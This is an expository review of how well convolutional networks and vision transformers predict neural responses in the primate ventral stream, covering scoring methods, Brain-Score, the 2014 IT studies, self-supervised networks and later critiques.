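# Convolutional networks and vision transformers as models of object recognition in the primate ventral stream

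## The ventral stream, the two kinds of network, and how a model is scored

The ventral stream is a chain of areas in the primate visual cortex that supports object recognition. It runs from the back of the brain forward along the temporal lobe, through V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are two families of artificial neural network that learn to name the object in a photograph. Neuroscientists use both as models of the ventral stream. To score a network, they show the same images to it and to an animal, then measure how well activity inside the network predicts the activity of the animal's neurons.

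Since 2014, CNNs trained to recognise objects have predicted responses in V4 and IT better than earlier models did. One proposed reason is that CNNs, like the cortex, pass an image through successive layers of local filters. ViTs lack much of that structure, yet many predict the same recordings about as well. It is therefore unclear whether convolution makes a network a better model of the brain or was just the first design to recognise objects well. The question is hard to settle partly because the measure of how well a network predicts responses depends on choices about data and statistics.

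### From V1 to IT

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, and from there to V2, V4 and IT. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews the grounds for calling this a hierarchy. From area to area, forward connections end in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, and feedback connections end above and below it. The timing of responses also fits a hierarchy, with each area first responding about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. Selective activity has reached much of IT roughly 100 milliseconds after an image appears. Damage near the start of the stream causes blindness in part of the visual field, while damage to IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, although this deficit varies with the task and some studies found none.

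V1 is the best understood of the four areas. Hubel and Wiesel found two main kinds of cell in the V1 of cats (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). A simple cell responds most to a bar of one orientation at one position. A complex cell also prefers one orientation but responds as strongly when the bar shifts a little, probably because it pools input from several simple cells that prefer neighbouring positions. According to the review of earlier work in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (Djambazovska, 2023), V2 neurons respond to contours and textures, and V4 neurons respond to orientation and especially colour. V4 neurons also respond to complex shapes.

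IT neurons respond to at least moderately complex combinations of features. A typical IT neuron responds strongly to about a tenth of the objects an experimenter tries, often with nothing obvious in common, so DiCarlo and colleagues reject the description of these neurons as detectors for single objects, which sometimes appears in popular accounts. When objects move or change size, a neuron's firing rates change, but their rank order across objects tends to stay the same. For example, a neuron that fires more to a chair than to a car usually still does so after both have moved. DiCarlo and colleagues call this property tolerance.

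Receptive fields, the regions of the image that can affect a neuron or a model unit, grow larger along the ventral stream. Vision researchers measure them in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length spans about two). *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives typical sizes of 0.5–2° in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2–10° in V4 and 10–30° in IT. The IT figure is loose, as three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues collect put the mean at 10°, 16.5° and 24.5°, with wide variation between neurons in each. V1, V2 and V4 also contain orderly maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons cover neighbouring places. The rear part of IT has only a crude map, and nobody has reported one further forward.

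Most of the model comparisons concern what DiCarlo and colleagues call core object recognition, the ability to tell an object from all others after less than 200 milliseconds of viewing, with no hint about what will appear or where, despite changes in position, size, pose and background. Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, add that the image falls within the central 10° of vision. They defend these limits on practical grounds, since the central 10° dominates processing in the ventral stream, 200 milliseconds is about as long as the eyes rest on one spot, and people are already very accurate under these conditions. The limits also favour feedforward networks, which compute in a single forward sweep, because one such sweep through the ventral stream may account for most of the processing in so short a time. Longer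 viewing brings in eye movements and probably more feedback.

The hard part of core recognition is invariance. A car casts a different pattern on the retina every time it moves, turns or passes into shade, and all these patterns must lead to one label. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. If each neuron in an area has its own axis, the population's response to one image is a point, and the responses to all the views of one car form a surface. In the retina and V1, the surfaces for different objects are curved and tangled together. By IT they have flattened and separated enough for a plane to divide them, so a weighted sum of firing rates, followed by a threshold, can identify the object. A few hundred IT neurons are enough for this. On this account, the ventral stream puts information already present in the retina into a form that a linear readout can use, without adding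 any.

Nearly all the neural recordings come from macaque monkeys. Kar and DiCarlo say macaques are used because they recognise objects about as well as people and make similar errors, their visual areas correspond to those of humans, and experimenters can record from and disturb their neurons in ways that they cannot in humans.

### Convolutional networks

A CNN applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A filter is a grid of weights, say three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it and adds up the products. The resulting numbers form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because all positions share the same weights, a filter that detects vertical edges on the left of the image also detects them on the right, and a three-by-three filter needs only 27 weights for a colour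 image (nine each for red, green and blue).

Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own feature map, or channel. A nonlinearity follows, usually rectification, which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear operation. Pooling then shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so that a small shift of the pattern leaves the output nearly unchanged. The next layer's filters span all the channels of the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of features. After several rounds, a final layer gives one score per category. Training adjusts all the weights, a little at a time, to reduce errors on labelled photographs, most often from ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand categories.

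CNNs resemble V1 by design. Lindsay traces the design to Fukushima's 1980 Neocognitron, which turned simple and complex cells into alternating layers of filtering and pooling. Growing receptive fields and increasingly complex features follow from how engineers build a CNN, so finding them in a trained network proves little about whether it is a good model of the ventral stream. Lindsay argues that only matches nobody built in, such as predicting real neurons' responses, support a CNN as a model.

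Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained versions of the four architectures that recur most often in this field. Three are convolutional:

- AlexNet is the eight-layer CNN whose result on ImageNet in 2012 set off the wide adoption of deep networks in computer vision.
- ResNet (2016) adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it, which makes networks of a hundred layers and more trainable.
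- ConvNeXt (2022) is a CNN redesigned with features borrowed from transformers, among them larger filters.

The remaining one is the vision transformer.

### Vision transformers

A ViT, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2021, first cuts the image into square patches. With the common settings of a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches, this gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network applies the same learned linear map to the pixel values of each patch to produce a token, a list of several hundred numbers. It also adds numbers that encode the patch's position, because the later operations would otherwise ignore the layout of the image.

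The tokens then pass through a series of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the image, using weights based on a learned comparison of their contents. A small network then processes each token separately. The attention weights depend on the image, so a patch showing a dog's ear may draw heavily on a patch showing its muzzle, wherever the muzzle is. A CNN's filter weights, by contrast, are fixed after training, and one layer can combine only neighbouring positions.

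Two other differences matter for the comparison with cortex. Receptive fields in a CNN grow layer by layer, whereas a unit in the first block of a standard ViT can already depend on the whole image. A standard ViT also keeps the same number of tokens throughout, rather than shrinking its map. Researchers sum up these differences by saying that CNNs have the stronger inductive bias, meaning what an architecture favours before it learns from data. The contrast is one of degree, however, because the map from patches to tokens is itself a convolution with large steps, ConvNeXt adopts much of the transformer's layout, and some hybrids combine convolution with attention.

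### Fitting a network to neurons

For Kar and DiCarlo, matching human behaviour is not enough, because a program could in principle give the same answers as humans on every image while working nothing like a brain. They also want the stages inside a model to correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the activity at each stage to match recordings from the corresponding area. The standard test of this match is a linear encoding model, a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of model units.

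*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) uses recordings from monkeys that saw each image about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. For each neuron and image, the researchers take the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears. The network needs to process each image only once, because its response to a given image never varies.

Researchers must then choose which layer of the network to compare with each brain area. A deep network has dozens of candidate layers, and choosing the best one on the same data used for scoring would inflate the model's score. Gokce and Schrimpf did reuse data in this way, but they checked their results against recordings that Brain-Score keeps private and found an almost perfect correlation. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) avoids the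 problem by choosing the layer on training images alone.

The regression itself has the form

y = Xw + ε

where y lists one neuron's responses to all the images, X has a row for each image and a column for each model unit, w holds the weights and ε is noise. A layer may contain a hundred thousand units while the experiment has only a few thousand images. Countless sets of weights would then fit the training images perfectly, and most would fail on new ones. Regularisation deals with this by restricting the weights. Ridge regression, which Gokce and colleagues use, minimises

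‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

so that large weights carry a cost, and the researchers set the size of that cost, α, by trial within the training images. Schrimpf and colleagues instead compress the layer to 1,000 dimensions and then use partial least squares, which bases the prediction on a small number of combinations of units, in their case 25.

Gokce and Schrimpf fit the weights on 90% of the images, predict responses to the other 10%, and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. They repeat this ten times with different splits. In Brain-Score's original version, the score for an area is the median correlation over its neurons, averaged over the splits. The result is the network's forward predictivity. Because the fit only predicts neurons from model units, and not the reverse, model units with no counterpart among the neurons don't lower the score.

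The last step is to correct for noise. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, and no model can predict that variation. To estimate how much of it remains after averaging, researchers split the repeated showings into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Because each half contains only half the data, they adjust the correlation r upwards to 2r/(1 + r), using the Spearman–Brown formula. A correlation of 0.68 between halves gives a reliability of 0.81 for the full average.

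Reliability is the share of the variance in a neuron's averaged responses that the images account for. A perfect model would predict that share exactly and none of the noise, so its correlation with the measured responses would be the square root of the reliability, which is called the noise ceiling. A neuron with a reliability of 0.81 has a ceiling of 0.9. If a network's predictions correlate with this neuron's responses at 0.54, the corrected correlation is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, and the network explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance that any model could explain. Without the correction, the figure would be 29%. Papers sometimes report the correlation and sometimes its square, so "0.6" and "36%" can describe the same result.

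The less reliable a neuron is, the more the correction magnifies chance errors. With a reliability of 0.09, the ceiling is only 0.3, so a chance error of 0.05 in the raw correlation becomes 0.17 in the corrected one. Many studies therefore drop unreliable neurons. For example, *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* keeps only those whose split-half reliability exceeds 0.4.

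### Comparing patterns of similarity instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network layer with a brain area without fitting a regression. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the brain area's two responses are, often as one minus their correlation, and records the results in a table. The same calculation on the network layer gives a second table, and the score is the correlation between the two. A high score means that pairs of images that produce similar responses in the brain area also tend to produce similar responses in the network layer.

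Regression and RSA assume different things about what counts as a match. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 50 behave exactly like IT neurons and 950 respond to something else. A regression can put all its weight on the 50 and score near the ceiling. RSA in its basic form counts every unit equally, so the 950 dominate the table and the score falls. Which score is more appropriate depends on whether one thinks a model only needs to include the brain's features or should have no others. Lindsay notes that regression has the practical advantage of selecting the model features that matter for the data, while RSA can compare whole populations across very different kinds of measurement. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare 37 models with both single-cell recordings from monkeys and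 brain scans from people.

The choice of scoring method can change which model ranks first. The conference abstract *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* compares modern networks with HMAX, a 1999 model whose designers set its structure by hand, based on simple and complex cells. The newest networks were better models of IT than HMAX, but no better as models of V1. For V1, HMAX ranked first under RSA but tied for first under one-to-one matching of model units to points in the brain scan.

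### The recordings

A handful of public datasets supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Subjects and method | Areas | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues (2013) | Macaques, single neurons | V1, V2 | Synthetic textures, 135 or 315 |
| Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) | Two macaques, electrode arrays | V4, IT | 3,200 grey images of objects |
| TVSD (2025) | Two macaques, electrode arrays | V1, V4, IT | About 22,000 photographs |
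| Natural Scenes Dataset (2021) | People, fMRI | Visual cortex | About 70,000 photographs |
| THINGS-fMRI (2023) | People, fMRI | Visual cortex | 8,640 photographs |

Majaj and Hong's recordings have had by far the most influence on the debate. They cover 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. To make the images, the experimenters took 64 objects in eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds at random positions, sizes and angles. This makes recognition hard, which was the aim. But Brain-Score's version has 2,560 images, or 40 of each object, and a random tenth of them will show objects that also appear in the training images. A good score on such a split does not establish that the fit would hold for new objects. The V1 and V2 benchmark is thinner still, with about a hundred neurons per area and only textures as stimuli.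 (Gokce and Schrimpf count 315 of these, Gokce and colleagues 135, presumably because they use different subsets.)

The THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD) addresses some of these complaints. In *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax of the ventral stream*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from V1, V4 and IT while macaques viewed natural photographs of a very wide range of things. The larger number of images meant less repetition. According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, the monkeys saw most images once, for 200 milliseconds, and a separate set of 100 test images 30 times each. A regression is therefore fitted to many noisy responses and scored on how well it predicts clean responses to 100 images.

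Human data come mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. It covers the whole visual system at once, but each measured point, or voxel, pools many neurons, and the signal is too slow to separate the first sweep of activity from later feedback. A match to fMRI is therefore a weaker test of mechanism than a match to spikes. Triple-N, a newer dataset, helps connect the two kinds of data. It contains recordings from five macaques that viewed 1,000 images from the Natural Scenes Dataset, so macaque neurons and human voxels can be compared on the same pictures.

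### Brain-Score

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare when each uses its own images, regression and noise correction. Brain-Score, a public platform that began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, runs every submitted model through the same tests. Submitters specify in advance which layer of the model corresponds to each brain area. Only some of the benchmarks can be downloaded. To be scored on the others, a model must be submitted through the Brain-Score website, which makes it harder to tune the model to the test. In a later essay, *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) argued that progress will be faster if models have to satisfy many benchmarks together, and that no single laboratory can assemble enough of them.

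The original 2018 score was the unweighted average of three numbers: predictivity for V4, predictivity for IT, and agreement with human behaviour. For the behavioural part, 1,472 people saw an image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it had shown. A model scores well on this part if it has difficulty with the same images as people do, so a model with perfect accuracy would not get a perfect score. The platform has since added V1, V2 and many other tests, and now includes dozens of datasets, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. The platform also lists ImageNet accuracy but does not count it in the total.

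The overall score is a poor guide for comparing CNNs with ViTs as models of neurons, and the separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT are much more informative. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that behavioural scores on the platform accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores for only 33%, largely because behavioural scores vary more between models. The two models then ranked highest overall, a hybrid of convolution and transformer and a relative of ResNet, ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores. The overall ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. When Ahlert and colleagues replaced the average score with the average rank, the new order of models correlated with the official one at only 0.47.

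Even those often fail to distinguish between candidate models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds that many quite different models are equivalent in alignment, their measured similarity to neural data. The paper proposes a stricter criterion that uses the relations between brain regions as well as the model's fit to each one. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and a model of that region should show the same pattern of resemblances.

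## The 2014 experiments that linked recognition accuracy to responses in IT

By the early 2010s, models of V1 could predict how a neuron would respond to a new image, but no model did so as well for V4 or IT. Attempts to tune a model to each neuron's responses in these areas had limited success on general images. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) instead looked for networks that recognise objects well, then tested whether those networks also predict neurons' responses.

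### The images and the recordings

The 5,760 images had the same design as those in the Majaj and Hong dataset and came at three levels of variation. At the lowest level, every object had a fixed position, size and orientation. At the highest level, an object could appear anywhere in the frame, turn by up to 180° around any axis and change in size by a factor of 2.5. Two macaques viewed each image for 100 milliseconds while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. A site is the tissue around one electrode tip, and its signal usually combines the activity of several neurons.

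Yamins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name an object's category from responses in either IT or V4. At low variation, both classifiers matched people who did the same task online. At high variation, the IT classifier still matched people, but the V4 classifier did much worse. Earlier models also did poorly at high variation. HMAX did worse than V4 even after the researchers had trained it on the test images.

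### The search through thousands of networks

The researchers next generated almost 6,000 small CNNs, none with more than three layers. Fifty-seven parameters fixed each network's design, including the number of layers, the size of the local filters, the thresholds and the kind of pooling. A program drew the filter weights at random from a range set by the parameters, whereas AlexNet learns its filters from photographs.

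Yamins and colleagues measured each network's categorisation accuracy and its forward predictivity for IT on the images the monkeys had seen. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier trained on the network's output units, and predictivity as the share of explainable variance that the network accounted for at the median IT site. They chose the networks in three ways and reported a correlation between accuracy and predictivity for each.

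| How the networks were chosen | Number of networks | Correlation between accuracy and IT fit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,016 | 0.55 |
| By a search for higher accuracy | 2,043 | 0.78 |
| By a search for better IT fit | 1,876 | 0.80 |

More accurate networks tended to predict IT responses better, regardless of how the researchers had selected them. More surprisingly, the best networks from the search for accuracy predicted IT responses as well as those from the search for IT fit, even though the search for IT fit had used the neural data directly. Networks selected for IT fit were less accurate than those selected for accuracy. The researchers also tested whether a simple design feature, such as the size of the top layer's receptive fields, explained the correlation, but no single parameter tracked IT fit nearly as closely as accuracy did.

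### The final model and its fit to IT and V4

If the correlation held beyond this range, a network as accurate as IT should predict IT much better than any of the small ones. To build one, Yamins and colleagues allowed deeper networks and mixtures of several networks side by side. Their search procedure, hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), resembles boosting. It finds a network that does well, gives more weight to the images that network gets wrong, and then looks for another network to complement it. The resulting network, also called HMO, had four layers and 1,250 output units.

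The researchers searched for HMO using images that differed from those shown to the monkeys in their objects, categories, backgrounds and lighting. HMO is therefore a cleaner test than the small networks, which the researchers had selected for accuracy on the same task they used to test the neurons. On the monkeys' images, HMO matched the accuracy of the IT sites even at high variation.

HMO's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it matched V4 best, explaining 51.7%. The best earlier model of V4, built from combinations of V1-like filters to imitate V2, explained 34.1%. Across the earlier models and the intermediate stages of HMO, Yamins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between recognition accuracy and IT fit.

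At a typical IT site, HMO still missed about half of the variance that a perfect model would explain. Yamins and colleagues suspect that much of the missing variance has little to do with recognising objects. They used the regression to predict the responses of the whole IT population, then compared the predicted and real populations by RSA. The two matched almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. The match was also good for new categories and for new objects, which were tested after fitting the regression on only 32 of the 64 objects. These results partly address the concern that random image splits test the regression on objects already used to fit it. But a comparison between whole objects averages over many views of each, so it can hide errors on individual images.

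### What the correlation says about task and architecture

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit a neuron's responses for reasons unrelated to how the neuron works. HMO's features, however, were fixed before the comparison with neurons began, and neural data were used only to fit the final regression weights. The same 1,250 units were used to predict responses at every IT site. The fit is therefore likely to extend to IT sites that were not recorded.

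The V4 result is even more informative, because the search selected networks only for accuracy at the top layer, yet an intermediate layer became the best available model of V4. Yamins and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the demands of recognition shape earlier areas of the ventral stream as well as IT. On their account, V4 neurons respond as they do partly because evolution and development selected them to provide useful input to IT. This explanation doesn't depend on being able to describe in words what any V4 neuron detects.

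Neither high accuracy nor a convolutional architecture guarantees a good fit to neural responses. Yamins and colleagues also tested an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model that has only the correct category label for each image. It predicted IT better than chance, because IT neurons are partly categorical, but significantly worse than HMO did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The random search also produced many convolutional networks that fit poorly. The researchers conclude that the task and the hierarchical architecture together constrain a network towards IT-like responses.

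This is a weaker claim than saying that the cortex is a CNN. All the networks in the search were convolutional, so a property they all share cannot explain the differences among them that the correlation describes. The comparison models from outside the search were much worse at recognition, so they may have predicted IT badly because of their architecture or because of their poor accuracy. Separating the two explanations requires a network without convolution that recognises objects just as well, and none was available in 2014. The correlation also covers only networks up to roughly the accuracy of IT, and it later broke down among more accurate ones.

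### IT responses and network features as a basis for classification

A network could predict neural responses without supporting object recognition, or vice versa. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested recognition directly in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. They gave the same classifier either IT responses or network features and compared how well it sorted 1,960 images into seven categories. The networks were HMO, AlexNet and a similar eight-layer CNN that Zeiler and Fergus had published in 2013.

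Comparing all the features with all the recording sites would favour the networks, because AlexNet has 4,096 noiseless features and the experimenters had 168 noisy sites in IT. Cadieu and colleagues therefore drew 80 features from each network and 80 sites from each brain area. They also added noise to the features, with a variance that grew with the size of the response, as it does in neurons. A check against the recordings suggested that this noise lowered the networks' performance somewhat more than real neural noise would have.

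They also had to decide how powerful a classifier to allow. With enough examples, a flexible classifier can succeed even on poor features, so a single accuracy figure says little about the features. Their method, kernel analysis, measures accuracy over a range of flexibility. It starts from the similarity between every two images x and x′,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

where φ(x) is the list of features or firing rates for image x, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The value is 1 when two images produce identical responses and approaches 0 as the responses diverge. With all these values in a matrix K and the category labels in Y, the regression weights are

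Θ = (K + λI)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ permits only a simple boundary between categories, and a small λ permits a complicated one. Cadieu and colleagues plotted accuracy on left-out images against 1/λ. Good features give high accuracy even with a simple boundary, which means that a few labelled examples are enough to learn a category.

HMAX and the models of V1 and V2 stayed close to chance throughout. All three CNNs beat V4. Only the Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT, and it did so at every level of complexity. When the researchers used 40 isolated neurons instead of 80 pooled sites, both that network and AlexNet did better than IT. The ranking was much the same with an ordinary linear classifier. People were probably still more accurate than the networks. They got 85% correct after a 100-millisecond view, compared with 77% for the best network with all its features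 and no added noise.

Another result in the same paper complicates the link between accuracy and IT fit. Cadieu and colleagues predicted the responses of each IT site from the networks and also from the V4 sites. V4 predicted IT about as well as the networks did, although classification based on V4 was far less accurate. Features can therefore predict IT well without making categories easy to read out. One explanation the researchers offer is that V4 and IT share internally generated fluctuations, which no model that starts from the image could capture.

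V4 and the networks also seemed to predict different aspects of IT responses. Across IT sites, the prediction scores of AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network correlated at 0.96, so the two CNNs succeeded and failed at nearly the same sites. The correlation between the scores of V4 and the Zeiler and Fergus network was only 0.48. That network missed over 40% of the explainable variance in IT, and nobody knew what the unexplained part represented. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks and the ventral stream compute in similar ways. They claimed only that poor recognition performance was no longer a reason to rule out that possibility, as it had been for earlier models.

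### Thirty-seven models compared by RSA

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, working in a different laboratory, found support in different data. They used a rank correlation to score 37 models on 96 colour pictures of isolated objects. The models included 27 older ones, from raw pixels to several versions of HMAX, and each layer of AlexNet counted as a separate model.

For human IT, the noise ceiling was between 0.26 and 0.48. None of the 27 older models exceeded 0.14, and all of them combined reached 0.17. AlexNet's correlation rose from 0.03 in its first layer to 0.24 in its seventh, just under the ceiling's lower bound, then dropped to 0.13 in the final layer, which holds the category scores. The pattern for monkey IT was similar, with a peak of 0.29.

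IT responds similarly to human and animal faces, even when they look very different, and it separates animate from inanimate things. The older models lacked these groupings, and AlexNet had them more weakly than IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained three linear classifiers on AlexNet's features, to distinguish animate from inanimate things, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. They combined the classifiers' outputs with AlexNet's layers, using weights fitted to human IT, and the correlation with IT on left-out images rose to 0.38, well within the ceiling. The same procedure did not improve the 27 older models. AlexNet evidently contained features that IT has and the older models lacked, although in the wrong proportions.

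Here too, models that resembled IT more closely were better at categorisation, in this case at telling animate from inanimate things. The correlation between resemblance and accuracy was 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT. Part of this correlation may be trivial, because animate and inanimate things form clusters in IT, and any model with the same clusters will both resemble IT and categorise well. But the correlation remained when the researchers compared things only within each category, at 0.45 for human IT and 0.67 for monkey IT.

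### Networks that learn without labels

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model of IT probably needs intensive training with labelled images. If so, CNNs have a problem as models of a developing brain, because no infant or monkey receives that kind of training. The version of AlexNet that Cadieu and colleagues used learned from about 15 million labelled photographs. Cadieu and colleagues raised this objection and guessed that animals owe much of their recognition ability to evolution and unlabelled experience.

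The 2014 evidence that labels mattered was weaker than it looked, because AlexNet differed from the older models in depth and number of training images as well as in having labels. The HMAX versions had learned from 884 images, and AlexNet from 1.2 million. A fair test would compare two networks with the same architecture and training images, one trained with labels and one without.

Contrastive learning made that test possible. It trains a network on altered copies of photographs, made by cropping, rescaling or changing colours. Training makes the network's outputs more similar for copies of the same photograph and less similar for different photographs. Researchers call such methods self-supervised because the training signal comes from the photographs, not from category names.

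Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that contrastive networks predicted the responses of neurons in several ventral areas at least as well as the best supervised networks. The match also held for networks trained on recordings of what children see, which are noisier and more limited than ImageNet. ImageNet pictures tend to be close, centred views of objects, so even without labels they help a network in a way that everyday vision does not.

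Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, compared how well networks trained with and without labels predicted human brain scans. They trained a modified AlexNet without labels, using five altered copies of each photograph and teaching it to distinguish them from the 4,096 most recent images, which were held in memory. They then trained the same architecture on the same images with labels. The label-free networks were worse at recognition. When each image was classified by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's output, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 59% for the supervised network. Yet in 56 of 60 comparisons, the label-free networks were not significantly worse at predicting the brain scans.

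How well the label-free and supervised networks matched the brain depended on the images. One set showed eight objects, some animate and some inanimate, at five orientations each. On this set, the label-free networks explained 94% of the explainable variance in the front part of the object-selective cortex, and the supervised networks explained 87%. On the other set, which showed 72 everyday inanimate objects, the figures fell to 32% and 28%. Training without labels did not worsen the match on either set, but a network that looks like a complete model of the region on one set can miss about two thirds of the explainable variance on another.

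Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, a contrastive ResNet predicted human brain scans as well as or slightly better than a supervised one in several visual areas. The human ventral stream has regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, which some neuroscientists attribute to built-in specialisation. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that similar selectivity emerges in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without labels.

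A network may not need to learn to tell images or categories apart to develop representations similar to those in the ventral stream. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), Xie, Huang and colleagues trained ResNets on computer-generated images to report where an object was or how it was turned. A network that learned only to estimate an object's distance from the camera scored 0.399 on Brain-Score, averaged over V1, V2, V4 and IT. The same architecture scored 0.412 after learning to classify the same images into 117 categories and 0.430 after ordinary ImageNet training. Among networks trained to estimate distance, position or rotation, those that performed better on the task also tended to have higher neural scores.

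Xie and colleagues examined the networks' internal features to find out why. Networks trained on different tasks had developed very similar features in all but their last layers. This seems to be partly because the training images varied in many ways at once, so a network that must judge distance for objects of every shape and pose ends up representing shape and pose as well. The researchers add that the neural scores are also likely too coarse to detect some of the remaining differences. The spatially trained networks scored lower on behaviour, but the behavioural test was categorisation, which favours networks trained on it.

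In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that categorised objects more accurately also fit IT responses better. They had not tried other tasks, so the result could not single out categorisation as the purpose of the ventral stream. A safer reading is that a CNN develops more IT-like features when it learns to extract some useful property of objects from highly varied images, and that categorisation is one of several tasks with this effect.

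### Fourteen CNNs and the higher visual areas of humans

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, questioned how closely CNNs match the brain. They objected that earlier human studies had used noisy scanning methods. Noise lowers the highest score a model could be expected to achieve, which makes that ceiling easier to reach. They instead averaged responses over blocks of pictures from one category, which gave much more reliable data. They compared 14 CNNs with areas V1 to V4 and two regions of human cortex that roughly correspond to monkey IT.

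For ordinary photographs of objects, lower layers still mostly matched lower areas best, and higher layers matched higher areas best. This remained true for many networks after the researchers filtered the photographs to keep only fine or only coarse detail. AlexNet and a few other networks fully accounted for V1 to V3 on pictures of real objects, meaning they agreed with a person's scans as well as other people's scans did. No network did so in the higher regions, where the best accounted for about 60% of the explainable variance.

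Both the brain and the networks separated animate from inanimate things, but the higher brain regions represented faces and bodies very differently, while the networks represented them similarly. The networks matched the brain less well on artificial shapes with no familiar category. On these, no network fully accounted for even V1 and V2, and only one of the 14 fully accounted for the higher regions. The brain appeared to group the shapes by both their overall form and their local details, and the networks mainly by local details. Training a ResNet on images with scrambled textures, a known way to make networks rely more on shape, did not improve the match. Nor did using CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections that was designed to resemble the ventral stream.

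Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam conclude that CNNs and the brain represent objects in fundamentally different ways. The 60% figure differs less from earlier work than this conclusion suggests, since Yamins and colleagues had reported 48.5% in monkeys and never claimed a full account. The comparison is also rather coarse, because eight categories give only 28 pairwise dissimilarities and the scans came from groups of six to ten people. The failure on artificial shapes is harder to dismiss, because a model of V1 should work for any image and neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about the visual system from simple artificial patterns.

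Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's method also raises a question, because they used basic RSA, which gives a lower score to a network that has the brain's features in the wrong proportions. AlexNet's 2014 results suggested that it had this kind of mismatch.

### Nine architectures after fitting

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much the proportions of a network's features affect its match to human IT. They compared nine CNNs, with 8 to 201 layers and about 1 million to 138 million parameters, with brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. For each layer, they found the 100 dimensions along which its responses to natural photographs varied most. They adjusted the weight of each dimension to match human IT, then did the same for whole layers. They always tested the result on people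 and pictures not used in the fitting.

The networks explained about 12% of the explainable variance on average without training or reweighting within layers. Training on ImageNet alone raised this to 19%, and reweighting alone raised it to 21%. Together they raised it to 48%, far more than the sum of the two gains. Training therefore seems to give a network many of the features that human IT uses, but in different proportions. With both training and reweighting, the researchers found no evidence that three of the networks matched a person's IT less well than other people's IT did.

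This partly answers Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, because a poor match without reweighting need not mean that a network lacks the right features. However, Storrs and colleagues tested only pictures of familiar things, not artificial shapes. They also showed the pictures one at a time in quick succession, the kind of design that Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam had criticised as noisy, so the networks may have reached the ceiling partly because it was low.

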